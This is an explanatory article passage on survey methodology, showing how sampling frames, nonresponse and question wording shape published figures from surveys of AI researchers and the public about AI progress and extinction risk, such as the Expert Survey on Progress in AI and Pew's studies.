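# Sampling frames and weighting in global surveys of AI experts and publics

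## Who a survey of AI opinion can speak for

Since the early 2010s, academics and polling organisations have asked people what they expect from artificial intelligence (AI), how soon they expect it and how much it worries them. Some surveys go to the general public of one or more countries. Others go to people who build or study AI, and journalists and governments often treat the results as the view of the field. People usually cite the answers as a single percentage for a large group, such as "AI researchers" or "Americans".

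When a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, Fortune (2026) cited a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, as their greatest worry. These numbers come from different questions, so they need not conflict. Both are meant to describe a much larger group than the few thousand people who responded, and how well they do so depends on how the survey teams found those people and on who declined to take part.

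### From a list to a percentage

Suppose a university institute wants to know what share of its country's 10,000 AI researchers would support a legal limit on the size of new AI systems. Those 10,000 researchers are the *target population*, the whole group the survey is meant to describe.

Nobody keeps a list of all 10,000, but the institute can collect the names of authors at a few conferences, which gives it 6,000 of them. This list is the *sampling frame*, the list or procedure that supplies the respondents. The other 4,000 mostly write software for companies and have never published a paper, so they have no chance of receiving the questionnaire. If their opinions differ from those of the authors, the result will be biased even if everyone on the list answers. Statisticians call this *coverage error*.

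The institute then draws 2,000 names at random from the list and emails them. Every listed author had the same known chance of being invited, so the 2,000 are a *probability sample* of the list, though not of the country's AI researchers. All the emails arrive and 300 people answer, so the *response rate*, the share of people reached who answered, is 15%. Of the 300, 120 support the limit, and the institute announces that 40% of AI researchers support it.

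In an invented survey, unlike a real one, the true opinions can go in a table next to the result:

| Group | People | Supporters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI researchers in the country | 10,000 | 2,100 | 21% |
| Authors on the list | 6,000 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Authors who got an email | 2,000 | 500 | 25% |
| Authors who answered | 300 | 120 | 40% |

The headline figure is 19 points too high. Coverage error accounts for 4 of those points, because authors support the limit somewhat more than engineers who never publish do. The other 15 come from *nonresponse bias*, the error caused by differences between the invited people who answer and those who don't. Of the 500 supporters invited, 120 (24%) answered, compared with 180 (12%) of the 1,500 others, perhaps because people who want a limit care more about the subject.

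The institute could also post a link to the questionnaire on a forum and collect another 200 answers. This would be *self-selection*, where people choose to enter a sample rather than being drawn for it. The institute wouldn't know how many readers saw the link but didn't answer, so it couldn't calculate a response rate for those 200 answers.

### Publics have a census, AI experts do not

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed the US public and a group of AI experts within a few months of each other in 2024. The methodology of its report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, shows how much surveying the public differs from surveying experts.

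Pew samples the public from a postal service file of home addresses that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It picks households at random, invites the adult with the next birthday to join a standing panel, and surveys the panel's members repeatedly. In August 2024, 5,410 of the 5,961 members it approached responded, or 91%. But most invited households never joined the panel, and some members later left. Counting those losses, Pew puts the cumulative response rate at 3%.

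Official statistics on the adult population may help correct a survey like this. Pew can compare its respondents with those statistics and weight the answers, counting some more than others so that the sample matches the official totals. If women are half of a country's adults but a third of the respondents, each woman's answer counts 1.5 times and each man's 0.75 times.

Surveys of AI experts have no known population to compare their samples with. Pew found no ready list of AI experts in the United States, and O'Donovan and colleagues found none of AI researchers worldwide. Pew therefore compiled 8,377 names from the programmes of 21 conferences and emailed the 7,933 people whose addresses it could find. About one in eight took part, or 1,013 people. Pew did not weight their answers, and in its *Q&A* on the study it answers "No" to whether these experts represent all AI experts.

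The expert survey had a much higher response rate than the public survey, roughly 13% against 3%, but it has a weaker claim to represent its population. Pew can compare the public sample with census figures and correct for a shortage of young men, for example. Nobody can detect a shortage of industry engineers in the expert survey, because nobody knows how many there should be. Even for the public, the check is limited because the census covers traits such as age and sex but not opinions about AI.

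### Who counts as an AI expert

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI expert, so they choose one that matches an available list of people, and the choice of list largely determines who can be surveyed.

Surveys of AI experts most commonly sample published authors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which invited people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues. This rule is clear and repeatable, but it leaves out engineers whose employers don't publish and whole fields that publish elsewhere. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI and ethics.

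O'Donovan and colleagues used a much broader sampling frame that included everyone who had posted a paper in four AI-related categories of the preprint repository arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. This brought in scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. The list had 165,226 authors, against about 21,800 for Grace and colleagues. The longer period explains part of this more than sevenfold difference, but the definition of an AI expert is also loose. Even this broader survey leans towards academics and English speakers, since the questionnaire was only in English and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

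Pew instead defines experts using conference programmes. Its 21 events included NeurIPS (one of the largest machine learning conferences), the two ethics conferences that Mitchell missed, and trade events such as the AI Summit New York. The definition covers speakers as well as authors, so it includes people who sell AI or apply it in hospitals and banks, but it excludes people who only attended. The mix of opinions depends on the mix of events, so Pew deliberately added groups that meet alongside NeurIPS, such as Women in ML and Black in AI, to reach people whom a plain author list would mostly miss.

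Older expert surveys combined respondents from more varied sources. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a questionnaire from around 2013 that drew on the participants of a philosophy of AI conference in Thessaloniki, the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Readers told only that the respondents were "AI experts" would be unlikely to guess that they included the members of a Greek association.

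Employees of the leading companies are a narrower group, but for some questions a more interesting one, because they see systems that nobody outside has seen. AIWI, an organisation that focuses on how AI workers raise concerns, opened a survey to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey excluded university researchers, smaller firms and every Chinese laboratory. Promising respondents anonymity also makes it hard to check that they work where they claim to.

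Open letters have a related weakness. Fortune reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, the companies with the most advanced AI systems, signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The letter is good evidence that those employees hold this view, but it can't be used to estimate what share of lab staff agree, because the signatures don't distinguish colleagues who disagreed from colleagues who never saw the letter.

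Surveys about regulation tend to target policy specialists, whom researchers usually choose using their own judgement. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) defined its target population as 303 academics, policymakers, industry professionals and staff of non-governmental organisations. The researchers chose them by looking for influential publications and leadership roles, and by drawing on peer recommendations and professional networks. Treating the list as the whole population removes coverage error by definition, but the results then describe only those 303 people.

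*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) used a list of only 92 leading experts and had a response rate of 55.4%, several times that of surveys of paper authors. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across all tasks.) The list probably favoured people the researchers already knew, as noted in the paper's discussion of limitations, and a high response rate does not correct that bias.

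Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, instead required participants to have either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. People could volunteer through a public form. Of the 272 participants, 163 came from the 826 people the team had invited directly or on a colleague's nomination. The other 109 came through the form or professional networks, where the team could not track how many people chose not to take part. The team warns that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than experts in general. The job requirement tilts the sample the same way, since it favours people who work on AI's harms.

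Some samples combine several definitions of "expert". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025; "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) used an email list made up mostly of NeurIPS authors, plus about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and the members of a fellowship in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing serious harm. Most of the safety researchers in the final sample came from that fellowship. An average over such a group depends heavily on how many people of each kind the researcher happened to email.

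### What the margin of sampling error measures

Published polls usually carry a "plus or minus" figure, the margin of sampling error. For a simple random sample of n people, pollsters normally calculate it as

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

where 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, because the margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For the institute's 300 answers this gives 5.7 percentage points. If chance in the draw were the only source of error, about 95 surveys in 100 would land within that distance of the true figure. The institute could report 40%, plus or minus 5.7 points, and follow the textbook exactly. The true figure was 21%.

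The margin-of-error formula uses only the number of people who answered, so it doesn't account for the engineers missing from the list or the 1,700 authors who never replied. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) explains that the margin applies only to probability samples and doesn't cover opt-in online polls. It adds that other kinds of error have no such measure, so nobody can know a poll's total error.

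In Pew's survey of 5,410 members of the public, the standard formula gives a margin of error of 1.3 points, but Pew reports 1.6 because it accounts for the precision lost to weighting. In its survey of 1,013 experts, both figures are 3.1. However, Pew didn't draw a random sample of experts. It wrote to all 7,933 people it had addresses for, and 1,013 chose to respond. The 3.1 points can serve as a rough guide to how much answers vary in a group that small, but it doesn't measure how far these respondents differ from AI experts at large. Pew itself limits its claims to the people who responded.

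Elections are the one place where pollsters regularly find out how wrong they were. *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* (Kennedy, 2024) cites a review of polling in the 2020 US election in which 55% of polls missed by more than their stated margin of error. It also mentions a proposal, based on more than 4,000 state polls, to double that margin. Kennedy works at Pew, so the criticism comes from within the polling industry. No election checks surveys of opinion about AI, so an error of the same size in them could go unnoticed for years.

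### How unequal answering changes a percentage

The damage from uneven response follows a short formula. Call the true share of people who hold some view p. Suppose people without the view answer with probability r, and people with it are k times as likely to answer, so their probability is k × r. Out of N invited people, N × p × k × r holders of the view reply, along with N × (1 − p) × r others. The share of holders among the respondents, q, is therefore

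q = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

Turning this round gives the true share from the published one:

p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

If a published figure is 40%, the true share is 31% if holders of the view were 1.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else, 25% if they were twice as likely, and 18% if they were three times as likely. If they were only two-thirds as likely to answer, the true share is 50%. In the institute's survey k was 2, and the formula correctly gives the 25% of authors who support the limit. It cannot recover the 21% figure because it corrects only for nonresponse among people on the list, not for the absence of people who were never on it.

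In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Under a post about the results by AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey, one reader objected that only 15% of those invited had answered and that unworried researchers might not have bothered. Another reader estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, a reported share of 40% would mean a real share of about 20% (more precisely, 18%). This reader thought a factor of three implausible, since the invitation mentioned only progress in AI, and noted that the largest differences in response rates between groups such as academics and industry staff were about 1.5 to 1.

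Those demographic gaps distort a survey's result less than a k of the same size would, unless the groups disagree sharply. Imagine two equally large groups, one of which is 1.5 times as likely to answer as the other. Half of the more responsive group hold the view, and 30% of the less responsive one, so the true share is 40%. The survey would report 42%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports that women answered at about 66% of the average rate, and people who had taken their first degree in Asia at 84%. The second gap would, if anything, make the published risk figures too low, since researchers educated in Asia tended to give higher ones.

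The formula gives the most bias when the opinion itself affects whether people answer, and there is little evidence on that case. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 questions, found many of them written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and declined. Nobody knows how many others did the same. Researchers can compare the people who answered with the people who didn't, but only on traits they can look up, and opinions about extinction aren't among them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round of the same series, compared 406 respondents with 399 people who had ignored the invitation. It found small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country, and notes that unmeasured differences could remain.

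### What a low response rate does and doesn't show

The probability r cancels out of the formula above. Suppose the institute doubles everyone's chance of answering, to 48% for supporters and 24% for the rest. The response rate is now 30%, which gives 600 answers, and 40% of the respondents still support the limit. The margin of sampling error shrinks to 4 points, but the estimate is as far from the true level of support as before.

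*Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) gives the general rule that low response does not bias the average answer if people's opinions are unrelated to their probability of answering. The bias equals the covariance of opinion and probability of answering (how far they move together) divided by the average probability of answering. For the institute, that is 0.0225 divided by 0.15, which is 0.15, or the 15 points in the earlier table.

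A low response rate widens the range of possible values for true support. In the institute's survey, 1,700 of the 2,000 authors did not respond, and 40% of those who did favoured the limit. If all the non-respondents opposed it, true support among the 2,000 would be 6%, and if all of them favoured it, 91%. Had 1,200 people answered, with the same 40% in favour, the extremes would be 24% and 64%. The extremes are unlikely in both cases, but the first range covers almost every possible level of support, which is a good reason to prefer high response rates without treating a low one as proof of error.

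Evidence from public surveys suggests that response rates are a weak guide to bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse and bias. It also describes an experiment in which Pew ran a quick survey with a 25% response rate alongside a slower one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. Jabkowski and colleagues examined 776 European surveys and found that response rates fell between 1999 and 2020 while bias did not rise. However, they measured bias by the balance of men and women, which is much easier to get right than opinion. The question is still open, because they also cite a newer review of 69 papers that found more bias where fewer people answered.

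Response rates also depend on which responses are counted. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses (4.3%). AI Impacts quotes 4% when comparing that survey with its own. Response rates can also differ between surveys that use the same list of people. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that used the author list from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI and offered a similar $50 reward, but its response rate was 6.2%, compared with 15% for the earlier survey.

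According to the National Research Council's report, Americans who do volunteer work are more likely to answer surveys than those who don't, so surveys came to contain too many volunteers as response rates fell. Weighting by age and sex can't remove this surplus because it exists within each age group and each sex. Interest in AI could bias AI surveys in the same way, since people who already have opinions about AI may be more likely to respond.

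## Expert surveys that invite authors from publication lists

Most of the widely quoted figures on what AI researchers think come from teams that collect the names of published authors and email them, as the invented institute did. The best known of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 round produced the estimate of a 5% chance of extinction that Fortune cited in 2026. The 2023 round had almost four times as many respondents and produced the same estimate.

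### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues looked up everyone who had published the year before in the Journal of Machine Learning Research or at any of five conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading machine learning conferences, and AAAI and IJCAI cover AI more broadly. The team invited every author whose address it could find, without random sampling. In 2022 it had used only NeurIPS and ICML and invited a random half of their authors.

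| Step | People | Share of the names |
|---|---|---|
| Authors on the list | about 21,800 | 100% |
| Team found an email address | 20,066 | 92% |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 85% |
| Author answered at least one question | 2,778 | 13% |
| Author reached the last question | about 2,640 | 12% |

The published response rate of 15% is 2,778 responses divided by 18,459 working email addresses. It excludes the 15% of listed authors who never got an invitation because the team had no address for them or the email bounced. Nobody knows whether their opinions differ from those of the other authors.

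Before the main survey, the team ran a pilot on two random groups of 1,003 authors, offering one group $50, or an equal donation to charity, and the other nothing. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the difference in response rates persuaded the team to pay everyone. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes, so $50 gives even a researcher with no strong feelings about AI a reason to take part. In the discussion under its post on the results, AI Impacts reported that it had already tried $100 and that this had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

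The main group got an announcement on 10 October, the invitation on 15 October and four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October. The paper compares the survey's 15% response rate with an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

### What the authors answered about extinction

The 5% figure summarises several questions. The survey asked nearly all respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of very advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asked each respondent one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

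| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the long-run effect is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Probability that AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| Probability that humans' inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% |
| Probability that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more. The means are higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The share who gave at least 10% ranged from 37.8% on the long-run question to 51.4% on the question about losing control.

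The team also asked about more than extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that it can't tell how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction and how much to a permanent loss of human power. Some respondents also wrote in other kinds of catastrophe. A headline that reports the result as a "5% chance that AI kills everyone" therefore claims more than the answers support.

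These answers date from October 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. That notice was still in place in June 2026, so 2023 is the latest round with available results.

A figure from a newer survey is not simply an update to ESPAI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. Researchers may have changed their minds over three years, but a different list of people, or a question that offered "stopping" as an answer, could also produce a gap of that size.

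### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Critics of the 5% figure suspect that worried researchers were more willing to take part. Scientific American introduced its article by saying that the survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective". Under AI Impacts' post, a reader who had conducted surveys noted that medical journals such as JAMA and the BMJ ask for response rates above 60% or 65%. ESPAI's rate is far lower. A low rate makes bias possible but doesn't prove it, so the strength of the criticism depends on what else is known about the people who answered.

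AI Impacts first notes that the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered it, because the emails named the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds, which had been in the news. In 2022 the team sent small batches of invitations under various logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Every version had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, but a logo that strongly attracted worried people would probably have produced a noticeably higher rate.

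People who do know the subject in advance can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the ESPAI question to an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among ESPAI respondents. Besides self-selection, the paper lists several reasons for the gap: the audience weren't AI researchers, the question had an extra phrase, people chose a band instead of typing a number, and more than two years had passed. Even so, the gap is a good reason to keep the word "risk" out of an invitation.

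A second reply is that few respondents dropped out partway. If unworried researchers had found the questions alarmist, many should have left on reaching them, but 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. There was slightly more room for bias at the start. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could have seen up to three pages, the third of which mentions extinction. If all of them would have given a risk below 10%, the share giving 10% or more among everyone who opened the questionnaire would be 32% to 44%, compared with the published 38% to 51%.

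That calculation covers only the roughly 3,300 of the 18,459 who opened the questionnaire. Because few of them left on reaching the extinction questions, AI Impacts infers that few others ignored the survey because they expected such questions. That seems reasonable for researchers who dislike these questions. It is less informative about those who ignored the email because the future of AI doesn't interest them, and they may also worry less about it.

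The best evidence against a large self-selection bias comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey because of the subject, yet their median probability of extinction or something similar was still 5%.

Only 10.3% of respondents chose the top answer, which described the subject as "a particular interest". If all of them gave a risk of 10% or more and none of them belonged in the sample, removing them would lower the published range from 38%–51% to 31%–46%, which is still a large minority.

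One table in the 2024 preprint seems to point the other way. In it, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% is probably a mistake, because another table in the same paper gives the first group a median of 5% for that outcome, which is impossible if 71% were above 10%. On the questions specifically about extinction, people who had thought more did give a higher median, 9% against 5%.

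None of this shows what the 85% who didn't respond think. Thomas Dietterich's refusal, described earlier, shows that some sceptics decline because of the questions themselves. In 2024 the team included a link where people who declined could explain why. Out of tens of thousands of invitations, twelve people used it, and two of them gave reasons that included objections to what such surveys lead to. If one non-respondent in ten had refused for that reason, and all of them would have given a risk below 10%, the published range would become 35% to 47%. Twelve people are far too few to estimate the real share, and the link has its own nonresponse problem.

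Similar results across rounds don't rule out response bias. The medians were 5% or 10% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but they would be similarly biased each time if worried researchers were always more likely to respond. The share giving a high number was less steady than the median, falling from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023 on the long-run question.

The pilot groups could also be used to test whether worried people were more likely to respond. Payment should attract people with little interest in the subject, so if worry had led people to respond, the unpaid group should appear more worried than the paid one. But 1,003 invitations at a 15% response rate yield only about 150 answers, and with two groups of that size, a difference under 11 points could easily be due to chance. Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring the effect, though the earlier $100 trial is a reason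 to doubt that this would bring in many new people.

### How large a gap it would take

The formula from the previous section expresses this dispute in terms of how much more likely the people who gave 10% or more were to answer than everyone else.

| Likelihood of answering, compared with everyone else | True share if the published one is 37.8% | True share if the published one is 51.4% |
|---|---|---|
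| Two-thirds as likely | 48% | 61% |
| Equally likely | 38% | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 29% | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 23% | 35% |
| Three times as likely | 17% | 26% |

A threefold gap in response rates between worried authors and others would be remarkable, since the invitation didn't mention risk. For the overall rate to be 15%, about 34% of the worried authors and only 11% of the others would have had to answer. Even then, between one in six and one in four authors would give at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The bias would have to be implausibly large to make this group negligible.

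The widely cited median of 5% is more sensitive to nonresponse. On the long-run question, 57.8% of respondents gave 5% or more. If people in that group were 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, fewer than half of all invited authors would give 5% or more, and the true median would be lower. The gaps in response that the team measured between demographic groups are about that size. Ordinary nonresponse could therefore make it false that the typical author puts at least 5% on a catastrophe, but it could not overturn the claim that many authors take the possibility seriously.

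A drop in the median from, say, 5% to 2% or 3% would change the headline figure more than the survey's substantive findings. People tend to choose round numbers when asked for the probability of something remote, and 5% is an obvious choice.

### Who answered less, and who never had the chance

Grace and colleagues looked up the gender, region, citations, career stage and type of employer of random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Besides the shortfalls among women and Asian-educated researchers mentioned earlier, they found that authors in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely.

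Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so a sample with too few women would slightly overstate the risk. But only about one in ten of the people invited were women. Even if the share of women who put the risk at 10% or more were 20 points lower than the share of men, weighting women up to their share of the people invited would lower the overall figure by less than one point.

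The gap among Asian-educated researchers has the opposite effect, since their median on the extinction questions was 10%, compared with 5% for people educated in North America or Europe. The shortage of industry staff may not matter for this question, since industry and academia both had a median of 5%.

The effect of seniority is less clear because it depends on the measure. In AI Impacts' breakdown, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least 5% on the long-run question, as did 59.0% of authors with 1,000 citations or more. Among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or longer, the share was 48.0%, which puts their median just under 5%.

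The paper does not report reweighting the answers to make up for any of these gaps. A commenter on AI Impacts' post asked for reweighting, but expected that adjusting for the traits the team had measured would have only small effects.

Reweighting also could not add anyone who was never on the list. Besides the AI ethicists and unpublished engineers already mentioned, the list leaves out authors who publish only at the main computer vision, natural language processing or robotics conferences, and researchers who published in 2021 but not in 2022.

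When the team expanded from two venues to six, it compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample and found very similar opinions. In the 2025 journal version, Grace and colleagues report that authors from the four added venues also resembled those from the original two. These comparisons suggest that the choice among similar conferences matters little, but they don't show how computer vision specialists, ethicists or unpublished engineers would have answered.

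### Question wording as a yardstick

The survey team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called high-level machine intelligence. It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it called full automation of labour. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, although the two events sound nearly identical because an occupation consists of tasks.

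The team assigned the questions at random, so differences in who answered can't explain the 69-year gap. The wording or order of the questions may have caused it. Respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all occupations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason.

A subtler change in question format also moved the forecasts. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, for example how many years until a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. The other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

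Researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others did, the largest difference the team found between groups of respondents. Suppose that half of the invited authors had studied there and that they answered at 84% of the average rate. Weighting them back to half of the sample would move the overall forecast by about one year, compared with 17 years for a choice between two reasonable forms of the same question.

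Survey results also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives only three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. Analysts have to fit a full curve to these points and then combine the curves of hundreds of people. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. The published dates were calculated by fitting gamma distributions and taking a plain average across respondents.

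Answers to questions about extinction also depend on wording. The median was 10% for the question about losing control of AI, but 5% for the broader question about AI advances, even though losing control is only one way those advances could cause a catastrophe. The narrower outcome can't be more probable than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the same thing happened in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine.

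Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. One group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated the result, and that a researcher who thought the risk was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. The reply is a fair defense of the median, but it doesn't show that people who typed 5% had a firm number in mind.

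The effects of question wording and nonresponse are closer in size for the share of authors who gave 10% or more. That share varies by 14 percentage points across the team's four questions. It would shift by 9 or 10 points if response rates differed by 1.5 to 1 between authors who gave 10% or more and those who gave less.

### A longer list and a lower response rate

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London designed their survey partly in response to ESPAI. They object that its team treated researchers as forecasters, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that AI Impacts, the organisation behind ESPAI, focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts has in turn criticised their methods.

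| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| List | Authors at six venues in 2022 | Authors in four AI categories of arXiv, 2020 to early 2024 |
| Names | about 21,800 | 165,226 |
| Addresses emailed | 20,066 | 99,516, drawn at random |
| Fieldwork | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| Payment | $50 | none |
| Reminders | four | two |
| Finished, as a share of addresses emailed | 13% | 5% |
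| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Comparison with non-respondents | gender, region, seniority, employer | none reported |

AI Impacts' own comparison of 15% with 4% is a little unfair because the 15% includes people who answered a single question and leaves out dead addresses. The 13% and 5% in the table are comparable.

The *FAQ* also criticizes the London team for choosing its population without transparency and discarding 20% of the completed questionnaires. The March 2026 paper answers much of this. It names the four arXiv categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language) and says the analysis kept only completed questionnaires whose respondents had clicked "yes" on the consent form. This exclusion is an ethical rule and is unlikely to favour one opinion.

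AI Impacts has a stronger case on nonresponse than O'Donovan and colleagues, who did not pay respondents and report no comparison between the people who answered and the people who didn't. They defend their response rate by citing a similar survey by Bao and colleagues, which got a similar rate. Bao and colleagues wrote to scientists who had published on AI, and 8% answered.

Of the respondents who named the country where they work, 25% named the United States, 11% the United Kingdom and 8% China, which suggests some distortion. China is one of the two largest producers of AI research, so this British survey in English probably heavily underrepresented researchers there. In ESPAI, people educated in Asia gave higher risk estimates, although nobody knows whether they would also name different worries.

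The finding that only 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, with up to three for each answer. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). A separate category for keeping AI aligned with human values and under control had 4.0%. A fear of losing control of AI could fit either this category or existential risk, so counting both might put the figure as high as 7%.

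The low response rate is unlikely to overturn this result. If researchers whose main worry is existential risk were only a third as likely to respond as others, their true share would be about 8%. Existential risk would then rank among the leading worries, none of which reaches 11%, but more than nine in ten researchers would still have named something else.

ESPAI's results were similar. When its team asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next 30 years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other. A researcher can give a catastrophe a 5% or 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. Most respondents in both surveys were also optimistic on balance. In ESPAI, 68% thought good long-run outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among the London team's respondents, 87%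 thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks greater.

The make-up of the sample matters more on other questions, such as copyright. Tech Brew (2025), covering the London survey, reported that 25% of respondents in the AI industry would let companies train models on any publicly available data. Academics were closer to the British public, of whom 20% agreed, and were even more likely than the public to insist on the creators' explicit permission. Since academics dominate the sample, a single percentage for "AI researchers" on copyright mostly reflects academics' views. ESPAI found no such divide between industry and academia on the probability of extinction.

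The survey by Bao and colleagues used a third list, made up of corresponding authors of articles in Web of Science, a database of academic journals. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% of the 2,352 scientists, the largest group, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, and 21% were plainly positive. ESPAI also found mixed views, with 48% of the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

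## Expert panels built from invitations, nominations and events

Author lists miss many people whose opinions on AI matter to governments, such as policy advisers and safety researchers. To reach them, survey teams usually write to people they already know of, ask those people to suggest colleagues, or survey conference attendees. This kind of recruitment is older than the big author-list surveys, and it gives the team a lot of influence over the result through how it selects respondents.

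### One questionnaire, four kinds of expert

In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking half a century of AI research. The organisers polled the audience with wireless voting devices, asking among other things when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Three years later, researchers questioned 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence. This group gave even odds that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which means holding a conversation well enough to seem human. The two surveys asked different questions, but their audiences also differed, because people who attend a conference on artificial general intelligence have mostly decided already that it is possible.

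Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at the University of Oxford, describe these polls in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. For a broader poll, they sent one short questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and the spring of 2013. It asked respondents for the year by which there would be a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person) existed. Respondents also estimated how likely it was that machines far better than any human would follow within 30 years, and divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, much as in the later ESPAI rounds.

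| Group | Invited | Answered | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence (median year) | Far better machines within 30 years (median) | "Extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
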